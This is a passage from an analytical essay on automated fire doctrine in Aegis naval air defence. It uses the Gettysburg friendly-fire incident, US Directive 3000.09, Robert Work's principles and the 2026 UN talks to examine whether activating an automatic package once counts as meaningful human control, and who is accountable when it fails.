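Scharre's argument about Iran Air 655 relies on correct sensor data, which the Gettysburg only partly had. Its IFF was unreliable, but none of these accounts reports an error in its speed or height data for the two jets. Whether the argument holds for the Gettysburg therefore depends on which conditions a doctrine statement used. The table applies four invented statements to the airliner and the two jets. It assumes that the cruiser's system received no friendly reply from the jets, that the second jet followed the first one's path, and that the crew had labelled all three aircraft hostile.

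| Invented statement for inbound tracks | Iran Air 655 | First jet | Second jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 m, faster than 450 knots, no friendly or civilian IFF reply | No | No | No |
| The same without the speed limit, so that it covers slow drones | No | Fires | Fires about half a minute later |
| No friendly IFF reply, at any height or speed | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Labelled hostile by the crew | Fires | Fires | Fires |

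The system would not have fired on any of the three aircraft under the narrow statement against cruise missiles, which is a better result than either captain achieved. But the Houthis were also launching drones, which fly much more slowly than cruise missiles, so a crew in the Red Sea would have had good reason to write something like the second statement. With that statement active, only a working IFF would have protected the jets.

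A crew could make such a statement safer by having it check that the IFF is working. It might count a missing reply only if the ship had received a valid reply from another friendly aircraft within the past minute. This check would have caught a complete failure, but perhaps not all of the Gettysburg's faults. TWZ quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults, which includes out-of-date IFF displays and replies that the system did not match with other sensor data. With faults like these, the ship could receive one jet's reply and miss the next jet's.

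The timeline also shows the risk of leaving a package active. If the captain had activated one at 18:21, when the E-2D reported the first possible missiles, and left it on, it would have been active for five hours by the time the two jets approached. The strike aircraft returned during those hours, while the IFF was failing about once an hour. Switching the package off whenever friendly aircraft were due back would have avoided much of this risk, but only if the captain knew when they were due. The Gettysburg's crew wrongly thought that all the aircraft had landed.

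None of the accounts cited here mentions doctrine statements, doctrine types or a package. They describe the engagement as the captain's decision. If that description is complete, there was no launch by Auto-Special without human action. A doctrine statement may still have affected how the system labelled or displayed the tracks. The published report has many redactions, which probably include the combat system's settings.

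### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

The strike group ran its air defence under what the Navy calls command by negation: a subordinate commander may act without asking, and a superior who disagrees has to step in. The superior is "on the loop", like a person supervising an automatic system, but supervises a ship's captain instead of a machine. The Gettysburg announced its first engagement by radio, so the staff on the carrier had a chance to object.

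According to Air Force Times, the group's lawyer noticed at 23:25 that a supposed cruise missile had friendly markings. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch on the carrier gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. In that time, a ship firing every 40 seconds, as the Gettysburg did, could fire about seven more missiles, and the illustrative ship with four guidance channels could start about 60 engagements.

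A supervisor in the same room as the consoles would probably react faster than a staff on another ship. Somebody watching an active package would also at least expect to intervene, while the staff had to work out what had happened. But the staff were trained, had the authority to stop the shooting, and had more information than the captain who fired. The laboratory results suggested that a veto would often be late or mistaken, and this case suggests the same.

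Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about 40 seconds from the first launch, or slightly more from the radio call. Hawley's complaint about hindsight seems to apply here too, because the investigators knew which of that night's messages were true. Their broader finding, that many people had useful information and did not insist on it, does not depend on the admiral's reaction time.

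### How close the cases come to a package failure

No published case involved the failure of a grouped doctrine package itself. The F-18 case comes closest in how the weapon was controlled, because one order released automatic fire that somebody had enabled earlier, but it involved a single automatic mode rather than several statements that a crew had written and grouped.

The absence of such a case is only slightly reassuring, because crews may have had packages active for very few hours, and investigators who conclude that a captain fired by mistake have little reason to publish which statements were active. Vincennes and Gettysburg show that people can fail badly with an Aegis system, but not that automatic fire would be safer. The Patriot losses show that crews can fail just as badly by trusting a machine.

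The Navy could test Scharre's argument much more directly. If it still has the recorded tracks from the Gettysburg, it could run them through the doctrine package the ship carried that night, with the IFF faults included, and see whether any statement would have made the ship fire at the jets. Doing the same for the aircraft that landed safely could also reveal mistakes that no accident has exposed.

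## Whether one activation counts as human control

When the captain of the Gettysburg ordered his two shots, it was clear who had decided to fire. If an Auto-Special statement had fired them instead, the last human decision might have been to activate a package hours earlier. This is predelegation, an advance decision that a machine may act under stated conditions. People disagree about whether such a decision gives a person enough control over a shot at a track that did not exist when the decision was made. The evidence consists of official texts and arguments, so it is more useful for judging the reasoning than for judging how crews behave.

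### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotates the January 2023 version in *NOTEWORTHY*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Auto-Special meets that definition. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in or on the loop.

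The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. It exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems may engage only "materiel targets", which means equipment, not people. Scharre's examples of such targets include aircraft as well as missiles, so the exemption does not distinguish between a doctrine statement for cruise missiles and one for crewed aircraft.

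A weapon that qualifies for the exemption goes through ordinary procurement. Officials still have to record why the exemption applies, and the weapon must still undergo realistic testing and comply with the law of war. But no senior Pentagon official has to decide whether this use of autonomy is acceptable. Aegis presumably relies on this exemption, because the separate one for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon that also has an autonomous mode.

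Even the full review would not examine a package, because the crew writes it later. The 2023 text requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, but only for weapons that originally needed senior approval.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and space. This seems right for a weapon that flies off to search for targets. The requirement limits a ship's weapons less, because each engagement may last under a minute even if the package has been active for a month.

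The 2023 revision widened the exemptions in one way that matters for ships. The 2012 text required people to be with a supervised weapon so that they could physically shut it down. According to Scharre, the Pentagon may now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, and the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks does not apply there. The usual justification, that an attack could overwhelm a crew on board, would not apply either.

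The 2023 text may not be the latest. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) treated the 2023 version as current at the time. The deadline passed in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update by December 2026. If so, the exemption for ship defence may have changed.

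### The case for deciding in advance

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues that one activation can be enough for human control. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) proposes seven principles. Under these, only a human may start a sequence of actions that could kill, and activating an autonomous weapon counts as starting one. The weapon may then complete the sequence by itself within the limits that people have set. On this view, human judgement is sufficient if each engagement is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

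A tested package of rules seems to fit the idea of human control well. The captain approved the conditions, saw how the rules behaved in local traffic, judged that a fight had begun and activated them. Each launch then carries out choices the captain made with more time than anyone has during a raid.

Work also makes a practical argument against requiring real-time supervision in every case. A US cluster weapon can release 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. He thinks such a rule could push commanders toward less precise weapons. Under saturation attack, a ship following the rule would fail to engage some missiles in time.

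Some official statements appear to depend on the same reasoning. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Auto-Special leaves the human on the loop, so the statement is true of it only if activating the rules is the critical decision. The official was answering questions about AI in targeting and may not have had Aegis in mind. The same report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that includes the possibility of AI starting actions while people monitor it.

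Work's argument is weakest in its comparison with the cluster weapon. With that weapon, someone has chosen the group of vehicles before the munitions separate, and the attack ends soon afterwards. A captain who activates a package before any raid appears has chosen no target, and an attack may never come. Work's principles also require the person who authorises the weapon to know enough about the target, the surroundings and any civilians nearby. A captain may know this at activation, but the knowledge goes out of date as aircraft come and go. The principles therefore give much stronger support for activating a package when a raid appears than for leaving one active for a whole patrol.

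### A kind of track and this track

The objection to counting one activation as human control is that the captain approves fire at a category of tracks without judging each target. A captain who approves automatic fire at low, fast, inbound tracks with no IFF response has made no judgement about a friendly aircraft that fits this description because its IFF set has failed. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must keep control over decisions to use force. Many critics call for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Work notes that some of them want a person to be able to deactivate the weapon at any step.

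*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control, which helps to show what divides the two sides. Direct control is how far the machine depends on a person while it operates, including whether the person can override it. Indirect control comes from design and testing that give people reason to trust how the machine will perform. A crew that has tested a package well has a lot of indirect control over it. The crew's direct control is the veto, which the experiments and calculations on supervision suggest is weak when the ship fires every few seconds. Hawley had a similar concern about poorly trained Patriot crews.

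A US delegation to the UN talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, whereas people can put judgement into the automation itself. This is a fair criticism of the view that Auto SM always gives more human control than Auto-Special. But it also weakens any defence of a package that relies on the veto, because an officer who lets each engagement continue by reflex exercises no more judgement than one who approves each by reflex.

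Supporters of advance decisions can reply that a person who judges an individual track may still judge it badly. The crew that shot down Iran Air 655 considered that particular aircraft, and Work thinks better automatic processing of the data might have prevented the error. The critics can answer that a person may know something the rule does not use, although this helps little if nobody has time to act on it.

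Both arguments seem partly right. In a large raid, most of the useful human judgement has to come before the first launch, whatever the policy calls it. The activation can serve as that judgement only if what the captain knew when activating the rules is still true when the ship fires.

### The same package in two places

Whether one activation counts as human control depends heavily on the setting. An invented package, for example, contains one Auto-Special statement for cruise missiles and another for aircraft that give no IFF response. In the first setting, the ship is in the open ocean during a declared war, with civil flights staying away. The captain activates the package when a raid appears and switches it off after half an hour. In the second, the ship passes through a strait under a busy air route during a period of tension, and the package stays active for the six-hour passage.

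Suppose each harmless aircraft that comes within reach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly meeting one of the conditions. The table adds two variations.

| Setting | Harmless aircraft within reach | Chance of at least one wrongful match |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean for 30 minutes, one stray aircraft every ten hours | 0.05 on average | 0.0005% |
| Strait for six hours, 20 airliners an hour | 120 | 1.2% |
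| Strait for three minutes, same traffic | 1 | 0.01% |
| Ocean for a week, five friendly jets returning every hour | 840 | 8% |

Duration and traffic matter more than the name of the place. The captain who leaves the package active for a week in the ocean takes a larger risk than the one who uses it throughout the strait. (In reality the chance per aircraft would differ too, since an airliner with a working transponder is less likely to match than a jet with battle damage.)

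Area has a similar effect. Halving the range at which a statement applies cuts the area it covers to a quarter, but it also leaves less time to stop a real missile. Work describes an American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially on longer missions or over larger areas.

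Whether one activation counts as human control can depend on the type of target, even when the other facts are the same. An aircraft statement that fires at the wrong aircraft kills people, while a missile statement that fires at a decoy wastes an interceptor. Work's example of a narrow target type is the CAPTOR mine, which sat in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it, yet he rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. A crew in the strait could move the aircraft statement to Auto SM and keep Auto-Special for missiles, which would probably protect airliners better than any improvement in the veto.

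The crew's ability to stop an engagement does little to justify the package in either setting. In the ocean raid, there are too many engagements for anyone to check, so human control depends almost entirely on the decision to activate the package. In the strait, if only one or two tracks look threatening, the crew may have time to judge each one, which gives it less reason to give up approving each shot.

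It seems reasonable to say that the captain decided to fire in the half-hour ocean raid, because the attack was visible, the period was short and almost everything the package could hit was hostile. It is hard to say the same of the six-hour passage, where the captain agreed to fire at whatever met the conditions without knowing who would fly past. The claim would be convincing again if missiles appeared in the strait and the captain activated only the missile statement for three minutes. A critic who requires a judgement about each track would reject the claim in all three cases, but would then have to accept that some missiles get through.

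### What the UN talks had settled by late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, but they did not settle how much control a person needs to be responsible.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press reports that about 100 states had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI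 weapons* (2026) that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the members settled for "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The reported outcome contains no rule for defensive systems on ships. States have therefore not agreed on an exemption like the American one, or on whether activating a package is enough human control. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A package for shooting down missiles would probably be restricted. But if its rules could interact in ways the crew could not foresee, a critic could argue that the package was unpredictable. If states adopted such rules, a navy's checks for interactions might matter legally as well as practically.

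### Who answers for a combined effect

Accountability is hard to assign in the hypothetical case of the friendly fighter, because neither rule was bad by itself. Each depended on an unwritten assumption about what a person would do.

Work's principles make it fairly clear who is responsible. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and people must take responsibility for any uncertainty in the outcome of an engagement plan. The captain approved the combination as well as the separate rules, so the captain is responsible for what the combination does, including any unpredicted effects. If a tactical action officer activated the package under a written order, that officer is responsible for judging that it was time to do so, and the captain is still responsible for the package and the order.

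Answering for an outcome is different from deserving blame, which depends on what people could reasonably have discovered. If the review board never looked at how the rules affected each other, the fault is largely the board's and the captain's. If the board looked carefully but the Navy had given it no tool for tracing chains from one rule to the next, much of the fault is the Navy's. The engineers could also be at fault if the software combined the rules in a way the manuals did not describe.

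Work would require an investigation of any unintended engagement against noncombatants, and he lists possible causes such as faulty design, poor training and enemy deception. The list leaves out sound rules that interact badly, though "inadequate testing of possible failure modes" comes close. His requirement would also not cover the friendly fighter, because its pilot is a combatant. (The Navy investigated the Gettysburg's shots anyway.)

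Blame tends to fall on people close to the shot, as it did on the Gettysburg's captain and the Patriot battalion's tactical director. After a package failure, the closest person might be a sailor who had three seconds to veto the engagement and did not. Blaming that sailor would be unfair, because such a veto can do little, and it would leave the faulty combination of rules in place for the next crew.

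Investigators could trace the fault more fairly if the ship kept a record of who wrote and approved each statement, which combinations the crew tested, and which tasks the crew assumed people would still do by hand. Directive 3000.09 already requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Applying that requirement to the crew's own rules would have exposed the two assumptions behind the loss of the fighter, perhaps before the ship sailed.
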